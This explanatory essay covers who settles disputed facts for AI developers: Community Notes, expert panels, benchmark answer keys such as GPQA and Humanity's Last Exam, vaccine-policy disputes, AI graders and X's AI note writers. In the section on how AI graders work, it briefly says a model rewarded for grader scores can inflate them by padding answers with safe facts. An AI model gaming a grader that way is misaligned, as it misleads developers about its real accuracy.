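In the United States, notes that cite a fact-check reach Helpful status 21.3% of the time, well above the average. The rate is 26.9% for writers the algorithm places on the right and 17.6% for those it places on the left. Perhaps right-leaning writers who cite fact-checkers are more likely to be correcting claims that both sides can recognise as false.

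Borenstein and colleagues conclude that contributors can't produce high-quality notes independently of professional fact-checking. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, since 93% of Helpful notes contain no link to a fact-check. Fact-checkers may also choose claims that are easier to disprove, which alone would make notes that cite them more successful. But counting links understates how much notes depend on fact-checking, because a contributor may learn from a fact-check that a photograph is old and then link only to the original photograph.

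This dependence on fact-checkers matters most for complicated claims, which volunteers are least likely to research themselves. If fact-checkers lose more funding after Meta's withdrawal from its American contracts, contributors will have fewer investigations to cite. Brandtzaeg and colleagues recommend combining the two systems, with volunteers finding and annotating large numbers of posts and professionals reviewing the claims that could do the most harm. Community Notes already combines them informally to some extent. A developer who uses both Community Notes and fact-checkers as sources needs to check what each note cites, because a note that repeats PolitiFact's finding adds little evidence to PolitiFact's own verdict.

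## Expert panels

Contributors to Community Notes deadlocked over a Los Angeles vote count that any county election official could have explained. A developer might reasonably prefer to ask experts. Governments already take advice from expert panels on vaccines and climate change, and AI developers pay doctors and scientists to write test questions and mark answers. These experts make fewer basic mistakes than lay raters, but somebody has to choose them, and they still disagree with one another.

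### How a panel reaches a verdict

The person who appoints a panel can influence its verdicts before it meets. The US health secretary, for example, appoints the members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the government on who should get which vaccines. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires such committees to be free of improper influence from the official who appoints them and to have a fair balance of viewpoints, but it doesn't define a fair balance.

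Members usually declare their investments, grants and consulting work. Someone with a stake in a question may have to abstain or leave the panel. Strict rules can exclude the people who know most about a vaccine, because they have often helped to test it. Similarly, Neumark and Shirley had written some of the minimum-wage studies they surveyed.

On a careful panel, staff or an outside team first write down which kinds of study count, then search for all of them and summarise the results, so that members can't pick the studies they want to discuss. Medical panels often then use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies have flawed methods, conflicting results or imprecise estimates, if they concern different people or outcomes from the ones in question,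 or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is observational, for example, but it deserves a high grade because the extra risk is very large and rises steadily with the number of cigarettes.

Under these rules, studies of California's fast-food wage would start at low certainty, and the conflict between the Clemens and Dube results might lower that rating to very low. GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the decision to recommend a treatment, so readers can see where members' values affected the recommendation.

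Members then have to combine their opinions. In an open meeting, junior members may follow the most senior or most talkative one. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Each member answers privately and gives reasons. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, the members answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

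*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, the range was 167 to 360. Nobody could check the answer, so the trial showed only that feedback brings experts' answers closer together. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) provides better evidence because it reviews studies that compared accuracy. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain pooling of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two.

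Feedback also makes the members' errors more correlated, because they have all read the same summary. Agreement in the last round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first, so a developer should ask for the answers from both rounds. It should also ask for the dissents, because an 8–6 verdict looks the same as a 14–0 verdict in an answer key, and the minority's reasons may show that the question is still open.

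### Economists who report their confidence

The Clark Center's polls of economists preserve disagreement better than most panels do. The center regularly asks over 80 economists on its US and European panels to vote on statements, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and lets them add comments and sources. According to the legal-business blog Adam Smith, Esq., a vote of "uncertain" means the economist knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" means the economist doesn't feel qualified to judge. An AI model that declines to answer rarely makes this distinction clear.

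When the panel voted in 2013 on whether a $9 federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 34% agreed and 32% disagreed. The rest were uncertain, had no opinion or did not answer. The panel's verdict is this whole distribution, and reducing it to "yes" because 34 is more than 32 would misrepresent it.

Economists also rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. As the Clark Center's *Methodology* explains, the centre publishes two sets of results. The unweighted one gives percentages of all panel members, including those who didn't answer. The weighted one leaves out those who didn't answer and counts each remaining vote in proportion to the economist's confidence:

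weighted share of an answer = total confidence of those who chose it / total confidence of everyone who responded.

The two can give different impressions. This example uses an invented panel of 40.

| Vote | Economists | Average confidence | Unweighted share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 12 | 5 | 30% | 30% |
| Disagree | 10 | 8 | 25% | 40% |
| Uncertain | 12 | 5 | 30% | 30% |
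| Did not answer | 6 | – | 15% | – |

"Disagree" is the least popular of the three answers but comes first after weighting by confidence. The weighting is an improvement if the confident economists have studied the question more closely, but it gives the same extra weight to economists who are confident about everything.

The organisers choose the members, and some critics think they choose too narrowly. Tyler Cowen, a libertarian economist, has argued that economists' views track the politics of highly educated city dwellers too closely to reflect expertise alone. His claim is hard to test because questions such as the effect of the minimum wage have no settled answer to check the panel against. The centre could ask members years later how well their old answers had held up, but they would be judging themselves.

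### GPQA and the second expert

AI developers have used experts mainly to write answer keys. GPQA, which researchers at New York University helped to create in 2023, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert wrote each question, and two others in the same field tried to answer it.

In a post on an NYU site, one of GPQA's creators reports that these second experts chose the same answer as the writer 65% of the time. The creators read the explanations from the experts who disagreed, and in a quarter of these cases the expert had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement adds a quarter of the remaining 35%, which raises the rate to about 74%. So up to 26% of the questions may have been flawed, although some experts probably made mistakes without noticing.

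Developers mostly use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly and the other missed because of a demonstrable mistake. The post estimates that between 74% and 100% of these questions are sound. It gives a range because an expert can agree with a question's writer for the wrong reason, but it suggests that such cases are probably rare.

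Models' scores now provide a rough check on the answer key. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top score of 96.3%. If that model never reproduced an error in the key, the key could be wrong on at most 3.7% of the questions, or about seven. But a model can match a wrong key by predicting the mistake, and the post's author expects some improvement at the top of the scale to come from this.

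The second expert to check one GPQA physics question pointed out that its wording was wrong and suggested a correction. The creators revised questions only after the first expert's comments, so they left the error in. Another revision would have cost more. GPQA cost about $120,000. Experts earned almost $100 an hour and spent roughly two hours on each question, which comes to about $200 a question, while Allen's crowd of ten could rate a news article for $0.90.

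### HealthBench and its 262 physicians

Many medical questions have no single short answer, so OpenAI asked physicians to write criteria for marking answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create HealthBench, a test with 5,000 realistic medical conversations and 48,000 criteria. A criterion might require an answer to tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. OpenAI uses an AI model, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria each answer meets. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher who works on another medical benchmark, said that marking each response against physicians' criteria was a very good way to evaluate models.

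The physicians didn't always agree on whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases, most of them marked by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In its own analysis, OpenAI found agreement of 55–75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the grading model.

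The agreement in more than three-quarters of cases could be largely due to chance, because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two physicians who each marked 77% of the criteria as met at random would agree 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or a little under 0.4. That is lower than the 0.52 in Lim's draft comparison of two fact-checkers.

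Little of the disagreement between physicians arises because some mark more strictly than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in marks to differences in overall strictness, and dropping the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the ones in between.

Missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in physicians' disagreement, though the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation had either problem. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should acknowledge it. This is encouraging for testing models on unsettled questions.

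HealthBench's criteria also mix facts with values. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort the criteria that several physicians had agreed on, and the models classed about 70% as *normative*, meaning they concern what an answer ought to do. A physician who marks an answer down for sounding too alarming is exercising clinical judgement rather than settling a fact. The 70% figure is rough because the models agreed with one another only moderately.

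### Humanity's Last Exam

The most public dispute over an expert answer key concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test organised by the American organisations Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions on subjects from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' paper in *Nature*, describes the selection. Contributors first tried their questions on leading AI models and could normally submit only those the models got wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine them, and the organisers approved the final set. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each.

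As with SimpleQA, choosing questions that models fail tends to preserve errors in the answer key. If only 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and models failed all of them, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed this filter, or 27%, before human review. Reviewers then had to catch these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. An earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says that reviewers could skip checking a solution if it would take more than five minutes.

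In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, used its own AI system and human reviewers to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions. One of the audited questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that these atoms lasted for milliseconds, that oganesson is probably not a gas, and that geochemists don't count it as part of the Earth.

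The maintainers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They argued that FutureHouse had used too few reviewers. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer others had doubted. When the maintainers counted every question that even one expert objected to, their figure rose to 25%.

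The maintainers have a point, because a rule that flags a question after one objection flags more sound questions as reviewers are added. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound questions, the rule flags 10% of them with one reviewer and 1 − 0.9³ = 27% with three. But the maintainers' own method risks keeping flawed questions. In their general audits, auditors, organisers and the original authors passed disputed questions back and forth until everyone agreed, and the authors and organisers had a stake in keeping the questions. The maintainers also defend some answers as knowledge from contributors' own experiments. Those answers may be right, but outsiders can't easily check them.

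In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba later had experts and AI models check every question on the test. Two expert teams then independently repaired the questions that could be fixed. This audit's results differ so much from those of the original audits partly because they counted different things.

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | A sample from the whole test | 15.4% expert disagreement |
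| Maintainers | Biology, chemistry and health questions | About 18%, or 25% counting every single objection |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology questions | About 29% in conflict with published research |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 left uncertain |

The 1,143 questions in the last row include those with wrong answers and those that Zhai and colleagues revised for unclear wording, faulty notation or a bad explanation of a correct answer. On the corrected test, AI models scored roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher overall. On questions with a revised problem or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. Some of that rise may be circular, because the team used AI models' answers to help find errors, although human experts made the final decisions.

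The models' ranking barely changed after the corrections. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed first and Grok 4.1 stayed last. A flawed answer key can therefore still rank models reasonably well, but it is much worse as a source of facts. A developer who rewarded models for matching the original key would have taught them its mistakes.

One revision shows that correcting an answer key involves judgement. Some AI systems work faster by letting one model draft text and another accept or reject it. The question was how often the second would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. The revisers changed it to always because they took the question to be about the algorithm. An engineer who had watched a real system might reasonably prefer the first answer.

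Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions uncertain, which is useful and unusual for an answer key. Among questions that failed the first check, uncertainty was especially common in engineering, the humanities and social science. Contested facts are most likely to end up among the uncertain questions. The test's maintainers have announced HLE-Rolling, an updated version that will add corrections and new questions, so developers will have to name the version they used when they report scores.

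### When experts are wrong for years

All these audits compare experts with other experts, so none would detect a mistake that a whole profession shared. Medicine offers a partial test, because researchers sometimes run a large trial of a treatment that doctors have used for years. For *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Prasad and colleagues read every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice.

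| What the article found | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The practice was no better than a simpler or older one, or worse | 146 | 40% |
| The practice worked | 138 | 38% |
| No clear answer | 79 | 22% |

One reversed practice was hormone therapy for women after menopause. Doctors had prescribed it partly to protect the heart, because women who took it had fewer heart attacks in observational studies. But those women were also richer and healthier in other ways. When researchers assigned the treatment at random, a common form of it did not protect the heart and seemed to increase the risk of heart disease. A model trained on medical textbooks from the 1990s would have given the wrong advice and cited reputable sources for it.

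The study's 40% figure overstates the share of established medicine that is wrong, though nobody knows by how much. Researchers rarely spend millions of dollars testing a practice nobody doubts, and a leading journal is more likely to publish a surprising result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices don't work, and researchers test 100 practices, including 40 of the bad ones. They would reverse 40% of what they tested, although only 10% of all practices were bad. The figure is also a poor estimate of panels' errors, because many of the practices in the study had become standard through habit, without any panel grading the evidence.

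An expert verdict deserves more trust when the evidence for it is stronger. Most doctors agreed about hormone therapy, but the evidence came from observational studies. A training set that recorded the grade of the evidence along with the verdict would have labeled their advice as less well supported than the case for penicillin.

### The replacement of the US vaccine committee

On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of ACIP. He wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that removing every member was necessary to restore public trust. He also pointed out that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028.

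The complaint about conflicts had some basis in the past. In 2009 a government inspector reported that 97% of the disclosure forms from outside advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2007 were incomplete. But a study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict fell from over 40% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024.

The American Medical Association objected that the removals undermined trust and upended a transparent process. Within two days, Kennedy named eight replacements, some of them prominent critics of COVID-19 vaccines. Two had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, which is also a conflict of interest, though one against a vaccine maker. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) boycotted the new committee's first meeting and kept publishing its own vaccine schedule.

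In December 2025 the new committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, leaving the decision to parents and doctors if the mother tested negative. The following month, the CDC cut the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the cuts, the new appointments and the committee's votes, in a case brought by the AAP and other medical groups. He found that the government had probably broken the law, including the requirement for a balanced committee. The government said it expected a higher court to overturn the decision.

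A new administration may legally change its advisers, and a committee that never changed would have its own problems. But this change looks like capture because one official with a long record of opposing vaccines replaced every member at once, without a new body of evidence to explain it. ACIP kept its name, website and formal procedures, much as Croatian Wikipedia had kept its rules on neutrality.

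### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

On November 19, 2025, the CDC rewrote a web page that had said for years that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency now called that statement "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines, and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported one. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed, with an asterisk, because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate's health committee. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change. His department said it brought the site into line with "gold standard" science.

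The AAP replied that researchers in seven countries had done more than 40 high-quality studies, covering over 5.6 million people, and had found no link. One of the largest followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who received the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were 7% less likely to be diagnosed with autism, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% less likely to 2% more likely.

The CDC's argument relied partly on the fact that researchers had studied MMR more than the vaccines babies get in their first months. But a second Danish study, published in July 2025, looked at aluminium, which many of those early vaccines contain. Among 1.2 million children, those who received more aluminium were no more likely to develop autism. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so by the standard on the rewritten page, the CDC could not claim that anything doesn't cause autism.

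### Telling a model to defer to officials

Developers have good reasons to make chatbots defer to public health agencies. The agencies employ specialists, and a company that follows them can defend itself if its advice turns out to be wrong. But suppose a developer had instructed its model to treat the CDC as decisive on vaccines. If the model searched the web, its answer about autism would have changed in November 2025, when the CDC changed its page, although the evidence had not changed. If the model relied on its training, it would have kept giving the older, better answer, which would have broken the developer's rule. A grader that used the new page as its answer key would have marked that answer wrong.

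A company that sells to the US government has a harder problem, because the same government that rewrote the page also judges whether the company's answers are truthful. Vought's memo doesn't tell vendors to agree with federal websites, so a developer that lost a contract for disagreeing with one might well win in court, but it would go without the contract for some years first.

Several precautions would help. The developer could name a set of bodies instead of one, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics, the World Health Organization and the health agencies of a few other countries, and have staff investigate whenever one disagrees with the rest. It could keep dated copies of official pages and require new evidence before the model adopts a changed verdict. All of these precautions carry some risk. Agencies sometimes copy one another, and in 2020 health authorities were slow to accept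 that COVID-19 is airborne, so a model that waited for several of them to agree would have been slow as well. The developer would also be deciding which agencies to believe, a job it had hoped to hand over.

### Trust in experts and the science court

Americans trust scientists more than they trust most institutions. In a Pew Research Center survey in October 2024, 76% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest, down from 87% in April 2020. Majorities of both Democrats (88%) and Republicans (66%) had this confidence, whereas 70% of Republicans told Pew in 2019 that fact-checkers favoured one side.

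People's trust in scientists doesn't automatically extend to a particular panel or agency. By the autumn of 2025, only about half of Americans trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines, the lowest share since the start of the pandemic, according to the health research group KFF. Some people had good reason to lose trust, so the decline could mean that the public was judging the agency correctly. About half of Pew's respondents wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, and nearly as many wanted them to stick to establishing facts.

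The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for the second group in 1967. His *science court* would rule on disputed facts behind public decisions, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, and leave the decisions to politicians. Scientists on each side would present their evidence and cross-examine one another. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the arguments but had no stake in the result. They would then publish their findings, including what remained uncertain. In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended trying it.

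Under the proposal, both sides get a hearing and the people who argue a case don't decide it, which is true of few arbiters of AI answers. In the dispute over California's fast-food wage, Clemens and Dube could question each other's choice of comparison groups in front of labour economists who had published on neither side. Even if these judges couldn't decide the case, they might establish which assumption accounted for the disagreement, and an AI model could usefully report that.

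Critics doubted that the court could keep facts and values apart. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that disputes over technology are often about who bears the risks, and that treating them as technical would give experts more power. Others feared that cross-examination would reward good debaters and push scientists to exaggerate their differences, or that the public would treat a provisional finding as final. The choice of question also matters, because "Did the policy reduce employment?" and "Did workers earn more in total?" are both factual but suit different sides.

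Minnesota came closest to holding a science court. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich suggested one to settle whether a high-voltage power line across farmland was dangerous. The farmers who opposed it also wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line. The two sides never agreed on the terms, and the court never sat.

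## AI models as fact-checkers and graders

A science court would need months to rule on one question, but a model in training can produce thousands of answers in an hour, so developers leave most of the grading to other AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic use them to grade political bias, and HealthBench uses one to grade answers against doctors' criteria. AI models also publicly check facts on X, where users ask the chatbot Grok whether posts are true and AI accounts now write most of the notes that the site displays.

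### How an AI grader works

To grade a long answer for accuracy, a grader usually splits it into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one, compares the claim with the evidence, and combines the verdicts into a score. Suppose a chatbot writes that California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 in April 2024 and that employment there fell by 3.5%. A search easily confirms the date, the amount and the employers covered. For the job losses, the grader may find the Clemens study, which supports the claim, or the Berkeley working paper, which contradicts it. The grader's verdict may then depend on which page the search engine ranks higher.

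How the grader splits an answer into claims also affects the score. If it counts four claims and rejects one, the answer scores 75%. If it treats the date, amount and employers as a single claim, the same answer has only two claims and scores 50%. A model that is rewarded for a high score can raise it by padding its answers with safe facts.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler grader to mark biographies written by small language models. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, broke each biography into claims and marked each one correct, incorrect or uncertain. The score was the share of claims marked correct, so an uncertain verdict lowered it as much as an incorrect one.

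A model can also judge a claim from what it learned in training, without searching. In their main experiment, Srey and colleagues measured how probable a model finds the words of a claim after a sentence such as "The following statement is factually true", and again after one that calls the statement false. The evidence for the claim is

E = log P(claim | "true") − log P(claim | "false").

Turning this into a probability requires assuming what share of claims are true. Leaving aside the paper's adjustment for length, suppose the words are three times as probable after "true" as after "false". If half of all claims are true, this claim has a 75% chance of being true. If only one claim in ten is true, the chance is 0.1 × 3 / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), or 25%. A developer who doesn't know how much of a collection is false can therefore put little trust in the percentages.

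Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 short statements in eight languages, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given one true and one false statement, the method scored the true one higher 78% of the time in English, 60% in Thai and 58% in Hindi, where guessing would give 50%. The statements were translations of one another, so the facts were the same in every language. The leading models are much larger and presumably do better, but a developer who has tested a grader only in English knows little about its accuracy in Hindi.

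### How often AI graders agree with people

Two members of the team with web access checked claims from eight biographies in each of three languages to test GPT-5.6 Luna's marking.

| Language of the biography | Claims | The two people agreed | The model agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 88.1% | 75.7% |
| German | 71 | 88.7% | 85.9% |
| Hindi | 71 | 100% | 83.1% |

For the English claims, Cohen's kappa was 0.73 between the two people and 0.53 between the model and people. The 0.53 is close to the 0.52 between PolitiFact and the Washington Post in Lim's draft comparison, but Lim's claims were campaign statements, while the English claims were mostly plain facts about people's lives. Agreement on disputed claims would probably be lower.

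With only 109 claims, sampling error alone means the model's true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 84%. The actual range is wider because claims from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together. The two checkers didn't read German or Hindi, so another OpenAI model translated claims in those languages into English. If the translator and the grader misread a sentence in the same way, the error would not show up as a disagreement.

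AI graders have done better in other tests. In HealthBench, OpenAI's grading model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, though the physicians agreed only moderately.

How much a grader's errors matter depends on how the developer uses its verdicts. Suppose a grader is right 80% of the time on both true and false claims. A model whose claims are 60% true would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, and one whose claims are 70% true would score 62%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but the better model still ranks first. This works only if the grader has the same error rates on both models. It also doesn't help a developer who needs a ruling on a single claim, because one verdict in five is still wrong.

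### Grok as a fact-checker

People on X ask Grok to check far more posts than any fact-checker could handle. In a working paper reported by Indicator, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted 447,083 posts that tagged Grok to check another post between March and September 2025. When they included other ways of asking and requests to the rival chatbot Perplexity, they estimated a total of almost 1.4 million, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots on X.

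Those numbers measure demand rather than accuracy. In *Fact-check?*, notes contradicted Grok on about 1% of the posts Grok judged accurate, but the comparison can't show which was right. To find out, a third arbiter, such as a panel of fact-checkers, would have to review the disputed posts.

Grok's great advantage over Community Notes is coverage. Most misleading posts never get a note, whereas nearly everyone who asks Grok gets an answer within moments, though the quality of those answers is uncertain. Grok also has a weaker claim to legitimacy, since one company trains it and no group of raters has to approve its replies.

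### AI writers on Community Notes

X lets outside developers run AI accounts that propose notes. The accounts receive lists of posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether a post is true. X puts posts with more requests on shorter lists, where a writer has better odds of success.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited regulation, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Part of this gap exists because about 18% of human notes argue that a post is not misleading, and X doesn't display such notes. Without them, the human rate would be about 11%.

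R Street also introduced a measure called the Verdict Success Rate:

notes rated Helpful / (notes rated Helpful + notes rated Not Helpful).

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Rated Helpful | 5,673 | 35,118 |
| Rated Not Helpful | 718 | 16,130 |
| Share that got either verdict | 20% | 13% |
| Verdict Success Rate | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The success rate excludes notes without a verdict to avoid blaming a writer for notes that too few people rated. But this also excludes notes that had plenty of ratings and got no verdict because only one political side liked them. Suppose an AI account writes 100 notes on partisan claims, of which five are rated Helpful, one is rated Not Helpful and 94 get no verdict. Its success rate is 83%, although X showed only five of its notes. R Street suggests that sending more raters to writers with high success rates could nearly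 double the number of notes shown. That assumes the notes still waiting are as good as the ones that got a verdict, which is doubtful when many are waiting because raters are divided.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field test that gives a fairer comparison because it looked at human and AI notes on the same posts. The researchers built an AI note writer that used Grok to search for evidence and an OpenAI model to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. They compared the 1,614 notes it submitted over three months with 1,332 human notes.

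On these posts, X showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI notes, the reverse of R Street's result. The AI writer had to wait until users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker kept only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 versus 0.18). Raters who judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post rated them equally 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2%.

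Neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI notes' advantage was largest on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated images and videos.

None of this shows that AI notes are more accurate. Among people who disliked a note, 31.9% called it incorrect when an AI wrote it and 31.6% when a human did, according to R Street. Li and Bakker found no significant difference either. Raters complained less that AI notes were biased or speculative and more that they were unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke. So AI writers seem to have improved the tone and sourcing of notes without reducing the errors that raters notice.

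Raters catch some obvious mistakes. The Columbia Journalism Review found one AI note that called President Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, and another that dated the end of his presidency to January 2021. Neither reached the public. A plausible mistake about a statistic would be harder to spot.

### X becomes the main writer

Indicator reported that eight AI accounts had written half of the notes visible in early May 2026, and described their operators as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. That October, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that X itself ran the six dominant accounts. In September, those six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes rated Helpful.

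The information came from X's own staff. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the software behind the accounts, which they call the Community Writer. They work at SpaceXAI, which runs X and develops Grok. The Community Writer handles a post in these steps:

1. One model predicts whether the post will ever get a Helpful note. On the longest list, it discards 83% of posts.
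2. Two versions of Grok research the post, and each writes up to three draft notes or declines to write one. One version is an ordinary Grok model, and the other has had extra training on Community Notes data.
3. Further models reject weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, one compares it with 200 recent successes and failures, and one checks screenshots of the cited pages against any pictures or video in the post.
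4. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute, including how they divide between viewpoints, and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail.

In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. Software rejected about five in six before any person saw them. The Community Writer submitted the other 40,000 or so, and about 3,600 of those were rated Helpful.

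Much of this is sensible. Volunteers have limited time, and the Community Writer's notes accounted for 52% of Helpful notes but only 22% of ratings. Checking screenshots also tests evidence. But most of the other models are designed to predict approval. If notes on a subject usually deadlock, the software will learn to skip posts on that subject, because its training data record that they never got a Helpful note. It could become very efficient while avoiding the disputes that most need an arbiter.

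Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer runs separately from X's internal systems and faces the same quotas as outside writers. DiResta thinks it still has an unfair advantage, because X can use Grok and search X's posts for free while outsiders have to pay. The Community Writer's notes aren't obviously better, though. Counting deleted notes, about 9% are rated Helpful, which is similar to the rate for other successful AI writers and lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers.

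DiResta describes running into this disadvantage in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), which is about an AI writer she built to draft notes on election rumours for her to approve. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often post their explanations on Facebook or X, where her software can't easily read them. The AI writer often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker reports what an official has already said.

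### What the raters still decide

Li and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed combining AI writers with human raters, argue that trust in the system depends on who evaluates the notes, not on who drafts them. Miller and colleagues make the same argument now that X's own software writes most of the notes. They call human contributors the "ultimate authority" because their ratings determine which notes appear. Users also choose the subjects, in a sense, since AI writers work from lists of user requests. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display shows that people clearly value them.

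X's defence is partly right. Neither Grok nor X's staff can put a note on a post without the raters' approval. AI writers also seem to have added notes without replacing those written by people. R Street found that people wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout its study, and Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% in about a year.

But raters can only approve notes that have been proposed. On 42% of the posts that had a Helpful note in June, every proposed note came from an AI writer. Miller and colleagues infer that human contributors saw the AI note and felt no need for an alternative. Some may have, but others may never have seen the post, or may have assumed a second note would get no attention.

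A few prolific people dominated note-writing before AI arrived, but they worked independently and had different interests and politics. A change in how X trains its version of Grok would affect more than half of the displayed notes at once. Raters would still approve each displayed note under the same public scoring formula, but a party's false claims could get fewer corrections because the software proposed fewer.

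In February 2026, X also began testing notes that Grok drafts and contributors help revise. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system decides whether a new version is a meaningful improvement. People still rate the result, but an AI model decides which of their suggestions to use.

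### Training a model on the community's ratings

In the same 2025 paper, Li and colleagues proposed using the ratings to train AI writers, a method they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. Ordinary training from human feedback often relies on a small group of paid raters who choose between two answers. The new method would draw on the whole range of contributors:

1. Train a reward model on past ratings so that it can predict how different kinds of contributor would rate a new note.
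2. Have a language model write drafts, and predict those ratings for each draft.
3. Use the predicted ratings to estimate the note score, i_n, that the bridging algorithm would give the draft.
4. Use that score as the reward, so that training makes drafts with high scores more likely.

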